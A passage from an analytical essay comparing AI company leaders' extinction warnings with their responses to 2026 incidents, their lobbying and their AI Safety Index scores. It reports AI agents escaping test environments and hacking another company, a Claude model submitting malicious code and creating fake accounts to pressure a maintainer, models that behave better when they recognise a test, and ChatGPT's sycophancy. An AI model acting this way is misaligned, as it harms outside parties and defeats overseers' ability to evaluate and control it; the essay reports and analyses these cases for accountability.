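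OpenAI therefore restricted Astra partly because its framework called for it. But the framework lets OpenAI's leaders reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice, so they could have read the early evidence more generously. The two-week pause also covered other models meant for release, and OpenAI said its new approach went beyond the framework.

No court had ordered OpenAI to act. California sued on 16 November, after both pauses and two days before the new rules appeared, so the suit can't explain changes that OpenAI had been making since July. EconoTimes reports that the state alleges at least 80 escapes from testing environments and wants a court order requiring safeguards. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state also alleges the July attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The state still has to prove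 these claims.

In July, any competent lawyer would have foreseen a lawsuit and advised OpenAI not to let the same thing happen again. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares, and a second attack on an outside company would have badly hurt the sale.

Lawmakers and technical experts wanted a slowdown, but President Trump said in the week of the September pause that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", Condon reports. OpenAI could have cited him as a reason to continue. Investors might also have preferred speed, since the company doesn't expect a profit before 2030. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom thought the August effort looked genuine but that market pressure would partly determine how long it lasted, according to The Next Web.

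Even a company with no fear of extinction would probably have paused, as OpenAI did, after its agents hacked another firm. But it would have had less reason to keep its largest run on hold until it had better evidence of alignment, or to stop nearly all its strongest models in September over one agent and a chatbot. Those two decisions are the best evidence in this episode that concern about losing control affected OpenAI's actions.

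### Anthropic after the British test

In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (October 2026) describes how the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

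The institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, but this did not make attacks less common. When asked separately, the model often answered that attacking would be harmful, so it could attack despite being able to recognise the harm.

The institute, not Anthropic, ran the test, and it had turned on internet access and turned off the safeguards against hacking. Anthropic still called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026), which is blunt for a company about to sell shares. The institute found that newer Claude models attacked less but more often said they were being tested, so some of the improvement may come from recognising the test.

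Anthropic's immediate response was much less cautious than OpenAI's. A few days before OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic argued that its own safeguards were solid enough that it did not need to slow down, and cited a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web. It is unclear how much Anthropic knew about the British test at the time. METR later judged the risk report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment.

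Anthropic said in August that it had no need to slow down. This fits badly with the idea that it is sincere but constrained by competition, because a company in that position would have said that it wanted to slow down but couldn't do so alone. Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down about a month later, after OpenAI had already paused without waiting for anyone.

Anthropic later reported slowing some of its training, as Cotra noted, but the slowdown's length and cost are not public. OpenAI's break-in damaged an outside company, while the British test apparently did not, which may justify much of the difference between the firms' responses. But Constellation Research's *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety* links to coverage of Anthropic admitting that Claude had hacked three companies. If those cases were serious, the two firms' situations were more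 alike than their responses.

### xAI and the milder cases

xAI's chatbot Grok has failed in public repeatedly, although none of its known failures came close to a catastrophe. In May 2025 it inserted claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change the next day, and promised to publish Grok's instructions and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. Less than two months later, on 8 July, Grok praised Hitler in posts on X. xAI deleted posts, launched Grok 4 the following day and apologised three days after that.

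Around New Year 2026, users used Grok to make sexualised images of real women and of children. xAI first limited image generation on X to paying customers. It then blocked edits that undressed real people, after regulators in several countries had started investigations and Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok.

Musk had put the chance of annihilation at up to 20% only months before the Grok failures of 2025. Yet when Grok praised Hitler, two months after xAI had promised closer monitoring, the company did not delay its next model. The failure was a reason for urgency even if offensive posts have nothing to do with human extinction, because it suggested that xAI had poor control over its models.

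OpenAI had an earlier incident in April 2025, when an update made ChatGPT flatter users and agree with them too readily. Altman admitted the problem two days after the rollout finished, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update the next day. The withdrawal was easy because the previous version was ready to go back into service. OpenAI later said that some of its testers had felt something was off, but it had launched the update because the measurements and user trials looked good. It promised to give such concerns more weight and let them block a launch.

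As in 2026, someone inside OpenAI had noticed the problem, but the company went ahead, and it changed course only after the trouble became public.

The best-documented cases at Google and Meta are older and milder. In February 2024 Google's Gemini generated historically absurd pictures, such as ones of racially diverse Nazi soldiers, and Google stopped it from generating images of people. Hassabis hoped to restore the feature within weeks, but Google took about six months. In March 2023 somebody leaked Meta's first Llama model, which the company had shared only with approved researchers. Meta tried to get copies taken down, but that July it released the next version for almost anyone to download.

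In the table, time to disclosure runs from when the firm is known to have noticed the problem.

| Incident | Time to disclosure | Action taken | Cost to the firm | Did the change last? | What the leader had said before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | 2 days after the main alert | Two-week pause of some training, largest run on hold, more monitoring | "Great cost and delays", no figure | Yes, so far, though another agent got out in September | Altman still saw superintelligence as the greatest threat (October 2025) |
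| OpenAI, September 2026 | 5 or 6 days | Paused its most capable models until 1 October, moved training offline | Up to 11 days of frontier work | Yes, into November | Altman wanted slower development (earlier that month) |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Unclear | Published its own assessment, later slowed some training | Unknown | Newer models attacked less | Amodei saw real danger coming closer (January 2026) |
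| xAI, July 2025 | Already public, explanation after 4 days | Deleted posts, changed Grok's instructions, apologised | Little | A new scandal followed within six months | Musk put annihilation at up to 20% (early 2025) |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | 2 days | Withdrew the update | Small | Partly, since warnings went unheeded again in 2026 | Altman played down the danger at the arrival of AGI (December 2024) |
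| Google, February 2024 | Already public | Stopped generating images of people | One feature for six months | Yes, until it had a new image model | Hassabis compared AI risk to climate change (October 2023) |
| Meta, March 2023 | Already public | Sought removal of copies | Little | No, the next model was openly available | Zuckerberg called fear of an AI takeover "hysterical" (2016) |

The leaders' statements predict these responses poorly. Musk's warnings are among the most alarming, but his firm's response was among the weakest. The longest stop in the table was over embarrassing pictures. Only Meta's response was clearly close to what its leader's views would suggest.

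Seven incidents at five companies are too few to support firm conclusions, particularly when they range from flattery to a large cyberattack. The firms also supply most of the information about what they gave up by being cautious, and they have good reason to exaggerate it. Incidents that companies never disclosed are missing, which probably makes secretive companies look better than they should. Condon notes that several other AI companies have disclosed models going rogue, so the count for 2026 is certainly incomplete.

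### Incidents before speeches

The order of events within OpenAI is more informative than the comparison between firms, because the leader and most of the company stayed the same. In October 2025, Altman agreed that superintelligence was the greatest threat to humanity. The following summer, OpenAI was still running hacking tests on its strongest models without the monitoring it now considers necessary. After the outage of 4 July, it repaired the damage and resumed testing within days. It restricted research for weeks and spent much more on monitoring after the break-in became public.

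OpenAI's explanation is that its leaders hadn't understood the earlier signs, which may be true. But the warnings evidently hadn't led the company to look very hard for such signs, even though the warnings are about agents escaping their developers' control.

Executives made their more forceful public statements after the break-in. Amodei's September essay cites the July attack, and Altman called for slower development about a month after OpenAI had slowed its own. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI then used the incident to argue for stronger standards across the industry. By December, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman were proposing shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, arguing that a lab that holds back alone can fall behind. They did not specify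 the first threshold or how a lab would pass it.

So in 2026 the incidents seem to have driven both executives' warnings and their firms' safety investments. More capable models may be behind all three, since they cause worse incidents, frighten executives and cross the thresholds in firms' safety frameworks. OpenAI gave two reasons for its August pause, the break-in and Astra's abilities, and outsiders can't tell how long it would have paused for either one alone.

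Executives' beliefs may still affect how a firm responds to an incident. OpenAI's leaders called the break-in a "warning shot" and held back their largest run to gather evidence of alignment. Leaders who thought the danger imaginary might have only fixed the security holes. But after an incident, firms tend to spend money on the kind of failure that has just happened. Most of OpenAI's new measures contain and monitor agents that misbehave openly. A model that behaved well until it was strong enough to resist correction would cause no incident before then, so a firm that waits for an incident would not pause in time.

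## Do the leaders support the laws their warnings imply?

A law could require firms to be careful before an incident instead of after one. A leader who fears human extinction, and who thinks competition keeps their own firm from slowing down, should badly want such a law. But critics suspect that leaders warn of extinction to get laws that suit their firms.

### The case that the warnings are lobbying

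The argument doesn't require anyone to be lying. Talk of extinction can impress investors and make the few people who build the most powerful models seem indispensable to officials. Legislators busy with superintelligence have less time for biased hiring software or invasions of privacy, and strict rules favour the firms that can afford to comply.

If complying with a law cost every firm $20 million a year in staff and audits, that would be about 0.06% of Anthropic's annual revenue, at its sales rate in the first half of 2026, and 20% of the revenue of a start-up that brings in $100 million a year.

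On the left, Ahmed's *Behind the AI 'Extinction' Power Bid* (2026) accuses AI firms of using unproven warnings to justify restrictions on smaller rivals. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026), the blogger Trent calls existential risk Anthropic's marketing department and writes that the word "frontier" in Amodei's September essay "functions like a moat". Karpf notes that when the essay appeared, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. On the right, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan for legislation "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026).

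These critics disagree about the remedy, and a charge of regulatory capture can be an argument for tougher rules or for none. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) calls Trump a fool for saying AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. Sacks serves an administration that has tried to curtail states' existing AI laws.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) turn the complaint that talk of extinction is a distraction into a formal argument. They find versions of it in a *Nature* editorial and in remarks by the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and the philosopher David Thorstad. In their reconstruction, the argument is that talk of extinction increases investment, lets executives dominate policy debates and turns companies' and politicians' attention to the future, and that if it does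 all this, it distracts from the harm AI does today.

Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, as warnings multiplied, but this doesn't show that the warnings caused the growth. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT explains both more simply. They also note that many signatories of the extinction statement had no AI company to promote. Uuk, one of the colleagues, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these risks, but the objection about causation doesn't depend on trusting him.

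### SB 1047 and the laws that followed

If the capture argument is right, large developers should support strict rules. California's SB 1047 tested this in 2024. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it exempted nearly every small firm. Developers would have had to write safety plans, hire auditors and be able to shut down the models they controlled, and the state could have sued them over serious harm.

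Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, as Garrison Lovely recounts in Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* OpenAI argued that the federal government should make such rules. Anthropic first asked for amendments, several of which softened the bill, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Musk said California should probably pass the bill. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

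Meta's opposition fits Zuckerberg's view of the danger, but OpenAI's is harder to reconcile with Altman's statements. In May 2023 he asked the Senate for an agency to license powerful models, and two weeks later he signed the extinction statement. A federal law would be better than fifty state laws, but Congress wasn't close to passing one. A leader who didn't mean his warnings would support regulation in general while opposing the specific bill under consideration.

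| Measure | Developers in favour | Other positions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047, California (2024, vetoed) | Anthropic, with reservations; Musk | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it |
| Code of practice under the EU AI Act (2025) | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed | xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security; Meta refused |
| Ten-year ban on state AI laws (2025, defeated) | OpenAI had asked the White House for relief from state laws | Anthropic opposed it |
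| SB 53, California (2025) | Anthropic | OpenAI wanted federal or European commitments to count as compliance |
| RAISE Act, New York (2025) | Anthropic; OpenAI, while asking for a federal law | Unclear |
| SB 315, Illinois (2026) | Anthropic | Unclear |

Anthropic's record is the most consistent in the table. In an essay of June 2026, Amodei says the company helped pass SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. But these laws mostly require firms to publish what Anthropic was already publishing, so they demanded less of it than of a rival that published little, such as xAI. The laws are useful to outsiders who want information, but supporting them is weak evidence that Anthropic would accept a sacrifice.

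xAI signed only the chapter of the EU's AI code of practice that deals with catastrophic risk, not those on transparency and copyright. This fits Musk's warnings, although that chapter may also have been the cheapest for his firm to comply with. Mistral signed the whole code in the same summer that Mensch joined other European executives in asking the EU to delay parts of the AI Act by two years.

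### Political money

In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped launch Leading the Future, a group of political committees with more than $100 million in pledges. It wants a single national framework instead of differing state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Meta soon set up its own committees, with tens of millions of dollars for state elections. Anthropic took the other side in February 2026, when it gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

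Brockman gave his own money, so OpenAI can say that it isn't a donor. But a year later Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, joined Altman in proposing shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. He could want those limits and still dislike the RAISE Act, but he would have a harder time explaining why he spent money against the politician behind one of the few AI safety laws that had passed.

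Anthropic could afford its $20 million donation. In the first half of 2026, the company took in that much about every five hours. But the donation set it against a much richer opponent with allies in the White House, so it may have hurt Anthropic more politically than financially.

### The employee letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, employees of several AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counts 1,134 signatories on the first day, all of them at companies that build frontier models. By 2 August the count had reached 1,324 (Willison, 2026). Amodei signed, as did Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

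The letter's signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI endorsed the letter in similar terms, saying the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (statement reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

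No firm loses anything from such a letter until a government uses the tools, so a company's endorsement is weak evidence of its commitment. The staff signatures are more informative because many of these people own shares that would probably fall in value if a government slowed their employers down, and most have no policy role to protect. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) presents the labs as each wanting to slow down but not wanting to go first. People who believe that would ask for this kind of outside help.

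In a different letter only days before, "essentially every major tech company" had urged the Trump administration to protect open-source AI, according to The AI Daily Brief. Anthropic did not sign. Willison reports that the company replied that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, but Amodei called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", in which a developer trains its model on the output of another developer's model.

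Anthropic's position on distillation fits the lobbying reading better than any other part of its agenda. Anthropic has more to lose from distillation than almost anyone, because its models are among the most worth copying. Amodei also argues on safety grounds that a copy may lack the original's safeguards and that authoritarian governments could use it. That argument may well be right, but a firm that cared only about its lead would take the same position.

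### Anthropic's draft bill

In June 2026 Amodei wrote that disclosure was no longer enough. He wanted an agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, to test frontier models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he called for mandatory tests for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published that month, proposed outside evaluators, continuing disclosure and accountability to the government.

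Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, were already drafting a bill, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would have required audits of the leading labs twice a year and frozen state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan introduced a version in July as the FRONTIER Act.

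In October *Politico* obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been quietly showing to lawmakers. The bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls.

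The swarm attack that Amodei warned of in September could do hundreds of times more damage than the bill's threshold, but a court could easily decide that an attack six months away is not "imminent." Under Anthropic's own draft, the government might therefore have been unable to act on a warning from the company's chief executive.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, lists other problems:

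- The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or to outside evaluators.
- The court would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer. The draft does not mention the harm of leaving it on the market.
- Evaluators could certify themselves, so they might compete to offer the least bothersome audit.
- The bill would override SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, and would stop states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

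Hashim thinks the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in some respects, including its provisions on security and automated research. The draft also leaves state child safety laws in place, which counts against the idea that firms talk about extinction to escape rules on present harms. But overall he considers it weaker than a bill that predates the summer's incidents. Nathan Calvin, the AI safety advocate, said the draft made him "viscerally angry".

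The draft would have placed little burden on small rivals. It would have protected every frontier developer, including OpenAI and xAI, from state laws and from an aggressive regulator. This is also regulatory capture, but the usual argument about extinction warnings doesn't predict this kind, because a firm that wants light rules has little reason to frighten people.

Anthropic's explanations are hard to reconcile. In October a spokesperson said the bill represented the company's framework and called its contents "sensible policies". As criticism grew, Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). On 7 December Amodei said that his team had gone beyond its task and that he had not read the text, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*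 (2026). He may be telling the truth, since chief executives leave many documents unread. But one might have expected a leader who considers regulation vital to human survival to read his company's bill before Congress did.

### Amodei's November plan

By then Amodei had published a much stronger proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the labs, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a way to control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. He still rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

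Under the proposal, as Parekh (2026) summarises it in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, labs would have to assess a model when they start training it or using it internally, rather than waiting for its release. Officials could stop a training run as well as a launch. Parekh, who spent two decades at Goldman Sachs, compares the evaluators to the examiners that bank supervisors place inside banks. To control the pace of frontier development, Amodei would rather block models whose safeguards are inadequate for their capabilities than cap compute, because a cap would not reward firms for making models safer.

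| | Anthropic's draft bill, October | Amodei's plan, November |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When the government could act | Imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage | When safeguards don't match a model's capabilities |
| What it could block | Release or use | Release or training |
| Who would test models | Self-certified evaluators, whom labs could pay | Government agencies or evaluators they license |
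| State laws | Mostly overridden for frontier AI | Mostly left free to go further |

Amodei also says that following the rules shouldn't shield a company from lawsuits. That would be an odd request from a firm that wants regulation as protection. Parekh considers the power to stop training the most far-reaching idea in the essay, close to requiring a licence to train.

In an essay published the same day, OpenAI leaders Altman and Brockman also say they want limits, but they propose no waiting period, no means of enforcement, and no role for the government.

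The November plan partly answers Karpf's earlier criticism. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he objected that bank examiners matter only because the government can punish banks, whereas Anthropic's evaluators have no such power behind them. The plan would give evaluators the government's backing, but those now working inside Anthropic still don't have it. Karpf's other complaint, that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the share sale, still stands.

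However, asking for a law is easy when it has little chance of passing. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, but a bill would still need Trump's signature, and he has said he won't slow AI down. Amodei's support will mean more once a bill has a realistic chance of passing and Anthropic's lobbyists have to decide which clauses to fight.

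### Does the proposer go first?

Anthropic has already adopted a weaker version of the speed limit. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and may lengthen the wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*.

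Suppose a new model would raise the leading lab's research speed from 1.5 to 2 times its unassisted pace, and the speed of a rival that automates less from 1.2 to 1.4 times. Each lab forgoes this gain while it waits, because it has to keep using its older model.

| Rule | Research the leader loses | Research the rival loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A law makes both wait 75 days | 37.5 days | 15 days |
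| The leader alone waits 14 days | 7 days | None |
| The leader alone waits 60 days | 30 days | None |

The losses are measured in days of unassisted research. A legal waiting period would hurt the lab with the most useful AI more than its rivals, and by most accounts Anthropic is at or near the front. That makes the speed limit the strongest evidence of sincerity among Amodei's legislative proposals. A lab that went first with a 14-day wait would lose much less research than one that went first with a 60-day wait, but it would still lose some.

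Anthropic's six-week delay was longer than OpenAI's two dated pauses combined, but it affected only one stage of one model. Outsiders have only Anthropic's word for the reason, as with the first Claude in 2022. A lab that was short of chips or unhappy with its preparations might also have waited until January to start.

Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. If slowing down raises the share price, a firm with no fear of catastrophe would do it too, so the delay is less evidence that Anthropic fears one. But one morning's trading is weak support for that link, and investors may have liked something else in the announcement.

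### Replies to the lobbying argument

Lovely's main reply, written in late 2024, is that most of the people who would be expected to profit from a scare campaign don't take part in it. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were then technology firms, and Musk was the only one of their leaders who had said explicitly that AI threatened human existence. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea "overhyped", and Tim Cook of Apple avoided the question. Zuckerberg tried to talk Musk out of his fears in 2014. According to Cade Metz's book, Zuckerberg was worried that lawmakers would come to think companies like Facebook might do the world harm, so he evidently expected warnings to bring unwelcome regulation.

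This is a good reply to anyone who imagines a conspiracy of the whole industry, but it works less well against a charge aimed at one or two firms. Amazon and Apple make money from many things and gain little from making AI sound dangerous, while a young lab that sells only AI might gain a lot. A commenter on Lovely's article made a similar point, suggesting that executives' views follow their different business strategies.

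The founders' histories are harder for the critics to explain. Altman and Musk gave their first warnings before either had a frontier model to protect, and Amodei was working on AI risk by 2016, five years before Anthropic was founded. Altman and Amodei also softened their tone as their firms grew, whereas executives using the warnings as marketing would have sounded more alarmed. An employee of a leading lab told Lovely that the founders' concern was usually genuine.

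Altman may have fully believed his warnings in 2015 and have since found that raising the subject brings him access and opportunities.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic has also lost business over its principles, most clearly in its dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its prospectus warns investors about the dispute. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, OpenAI and Google were negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. Nearly a thousand of their employees urged them not to give in to the military's demands.

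Anthropic alone bore the loss in this dispute, and its rivals stood to gain. A firm that took positions only for profit would have compromised. So the dispute is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders will accept a loss for something they believe in.

It is weaker evidence of their fear of extinction, although the two subjects overlap. An AI system that escaped human control would be more dangerous if it were in charge of weapons, and a government could use mass surveillance to make its power permanent. But refusing these uses doesn't slow the development of stronger models or make them safer.

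The dispute may also help explain why the draft bill is weak, though Anthropic may have good reasons to fear the government. Hashim sees the draft as the company's attempt to protect itself from "a capricious executive branch" that has targeted it. In June the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, and the draft would have given the same department the power to block models, subject to a check by a court. Even in November, Amodei wanted a defined process to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions.

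### Rules that cost their supporter more

Sincerity and self-interest are especially hard to separate at Anthropic, because Amodei's strategy deliberately combines them. In what he calls a "Race to the Top," Anthropic shows that careful practices are possible, and competition for staff and customers makes other firms copy them. He tells new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He also writes that the strategy works better for the leading company. Anyone who believes this will think that whatever helps Anthropic win also makes the world safer, and will never have to consider which of the two goals motivates him.

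Outsiders can learn more from rules that would hurt the supporter more than its rivals, since a selfish firm would oppose those.

| Measure | Who would bear most of the cost | Did its supporter go first? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047 | All the largest developers | No |
| SB 53, RAISE, SB 315 | Large developers that had published little | Anthropic already published most of it |
| Crackdown on distillation | Developers that copy stronger models | Not applicable |
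| Tools to pace AI, as in the employee letter | Nobody, until governments use them | No |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The public, if a dangerous model stayed on sale | No |
| Waiting period for AI that improves AI | The lab with the most automated research | Anthropic, for 14 days instead of 60 to 90 |

Only the waiting period comes close to passing this test. It would pass more clearly if Anthropic kept to it while a rival that didn't wait was catching up, or if Anthropic extended its own wait to the 60 days it wants the law to require of everyone.

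## Do firms whose leaders warn more do more for safety?

A waiting period is one decision at one firm. To find out whether firms whose leaders warn more also do more for safety, we have to compare all nine on one scale. The AI Safety Index is the closest thing to such a scale.

### The Index scores

The Future of Life Institute averages each firm's grades in six domains on the American grade-point scale, where an A counts as 4 points, a C as 2 and an F as 0. The table shows the Summer 2026 scores next to the grades from the previous edition, Winter 2025. We calculated the last column ourselves, leaving out the information-sharing domain, which gives credit for public statements.

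| Developer | Did its leader sign the 2023 extinction statement? | Winter 2025 grade | Summer 2026 score | Score without information sharing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | 2.66 | 2.53 |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | 2.28 | 2.20 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | 2.01 | 1.87 |
| Meta | No | D | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | No | D | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D− | 0.87 | 0.84 |
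| xAI | No | D | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek | No | D | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Mistral | No | Not graded | 0.33 | 0.26 |

Anthropic received the highest grade, but it was only a C+. The reviewers grade against an absolute standard, and at least one of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, sets it very high. In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, Cumming (2025) quotes Russell as wanting proof that the yearly risk of losing control of AI is as low as one in a hundred million.

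The top three firms are the ones whose chief executives signed the extinction statement. None of the other six leaders is among the first 250 names on the Center for AI Safety's list of signatories.

### A rank test

We, not the institute, calculated how often chance alone would put all three signatories in the top three places. If signing had no connection with safety, they would be equally likely to land in any three of the nine places. There are (9 × 8 × 7) ÷ (3 × 2 × 1) = 84 possible sets of three places, and only one of them is first, second and third, so chance would produce this result once in 84 times, or 1.2% of the time.

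Musk didn't sign the statement, but he warns of annihilation, so leaving him out makes the warnings look better than they should. With him, the four warners rank 1, 2, 3 and 7, which adds up to 13. A lower sum means that the warners did better. There are 126 possible sets of four places, and seven of them add up to 13 or less:

| Sum of the four ranks | Sets of places |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
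| 11 | 1, 2, 3, 5 |
| 12 | 1, 2, 3, 6 and 1, 2, 4, 5 |
| 13 | 1, 2, 3, 7 and 1, 2, 4, 6 and 1, 3, 4, 5 |

Seven in 126 is 5.6%, and researchers usually require less than 5% to call a result statistically significant. xAI missed sixth place by 0.22 points. If it had come sixth, the sum would have been 12 and the chance 3.2%.

We also need to revise two of our earlier labels, which classed Zhang Peng of Z.ai and Arthur Mensch of Mistral as silent. Zhang arguably counts as a warner, since Cumming reports that Z.ai's chief executive signed the 2025 call to ban superintelligence until it is controllable and has public support. The institute found that Mistral's leaders consistently downplay frontier risk and sometimes dismiss it, which puts Mensch closer to Zuckerberg. Altman could move too, since we classed him as mixed.

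| Who counts as a warner | Ranks | Sets that do at least as well | Chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei, Altman, Hassabis | 1, 2, 3 | 1 of 84 | 1.2% |
| The same three and Musk | 1, 2, 3, 7 | 7 of 126 | 5.6% |
| The same three, Musk and Zhang | 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 | 7 of 126 | 5.6% |
| Amodei, Hassabis and Musk | 1, 3, 7 | 16 of 84 | 19% |
| Amodei, Hassabis, Musk and Zhang | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 26 of 126 | 21% |

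The fourth row follows our original labels most closely, and its result is one of the weakest. We chose all of these groupings after the scores were out, and anyone could get a strong result by choosing the first row.

The test also treats the nine firms as separate cases, though they aren't fully separate. Altman and Musk founded OpenAI together, and Amodei worked there before starting Anthropic. If the founders picked up both their fears and their safety practices from the same small circle, we have fewer than nine independent observations.

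### What else could explain the ranking?

We first checked whether the warnings themselves had raised the grades by removing the information-sharing domain, which gives credit for statements. We multiplied each overall score by six, subtracted the grade for that domain and divided by five. The institute rounds its letter grades down, so the new scores could be up to 0.08 too high. The order stayed the same, apart from a virtual tie between Z.ai and Alibaba. The chances also stayed at 1 in 84 and 7 in 126, so the credit for statements did not create the pattern.

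Leaving out a second domain, current harms, changes the result more. This domain mostly covers benchmarks, privacy and harm to users, which we have treated as ordinary product safety. xAI got an F in it after users made sexualised images of real people with Grok. xAI rises to fifth place on the letter grades for the other four domains, and the chance of the four warners doing so well falls to 2 in 126, or 1.6%. But xAI's lead over the two Chinese firms below it is uncertain because the grades are rounded. Poor control over a chatbot may also be evidence of how a firm would handle a more dangerous model.

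The pattern looks different when we split the grades by domain. The next table shows the average letter grade in each domain for the three signatories' firms and for the other six.

| Domain | Three signatories' firms | Other six firms | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk assessment | 2.30 | 0.33 | 1.97 |
| Information sharing | 2.90 | 0.95 | 1.95 |
| Governance and accountability | 2.23 | 0.33 | 1.90 |
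| Safety frameworks | 2.33 | 0.68 | 1.65 |
| Current harms | 2.23 | 0.80 | 1.43 |
| Existential safety | 1.20 | 0.00 | 1.20 |

The signatories' lead is smallest in existential safety, the subject of the statement they signed. This is partly because the other six firms all got an F there, the lowest possible grade. Still, the reviewers thought that the top three had "no explicit safety strategy" and had scored higher only because of their research and their support for outside researchers. That research is a real investment, and this domain is the closest the Index comes to measuring investment in preventing catastrophe. On this measure, the warners deserve some credit, but much less than their overall lead suggests.

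The reviewers also found that no company had run a controlled trial to measure how much its flagship model in the Index helps people cause harm. One reviewer called this gap "a big threat vector". Such a trial is expensive because it needs volunteers, supervision and time, but a leader who fears that AI will help someone make a pathogen would have an obvious reason to pay for one.

Whether a firm answered the institute's survey matches the ranking better than any of our definitions of a warner. The five firms that answered hold the top five places, which would happen by chance once in 126 times. Answering earns a firm some credit directly and gives reviewers more evidence to grade. Careful firms may also be more willing to answer. With only nine firms, a label can easily fit the ranking without explaining much about them.

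Firm size also fits the ranking well. The five largest frontier developers, by Epoch AI's count, are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7 respectively. Only four of the 126 possible sets of five firms do as well or better, so the probability of such a result by chance is 3.2%, lower than for the four warners. Among these five firms alone, the signatories still take the top three places, but that would happen by chance one time in ten. If Musk counts as a warner, the only large firm left for comparison is Meta, which came fourth of the five. A firm placed at random would come fourth or fifth 40% of the time.

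Wealth on its own does worse. Meta and Google's parent company are far richer than Anthropic, and Anthropic beat both.

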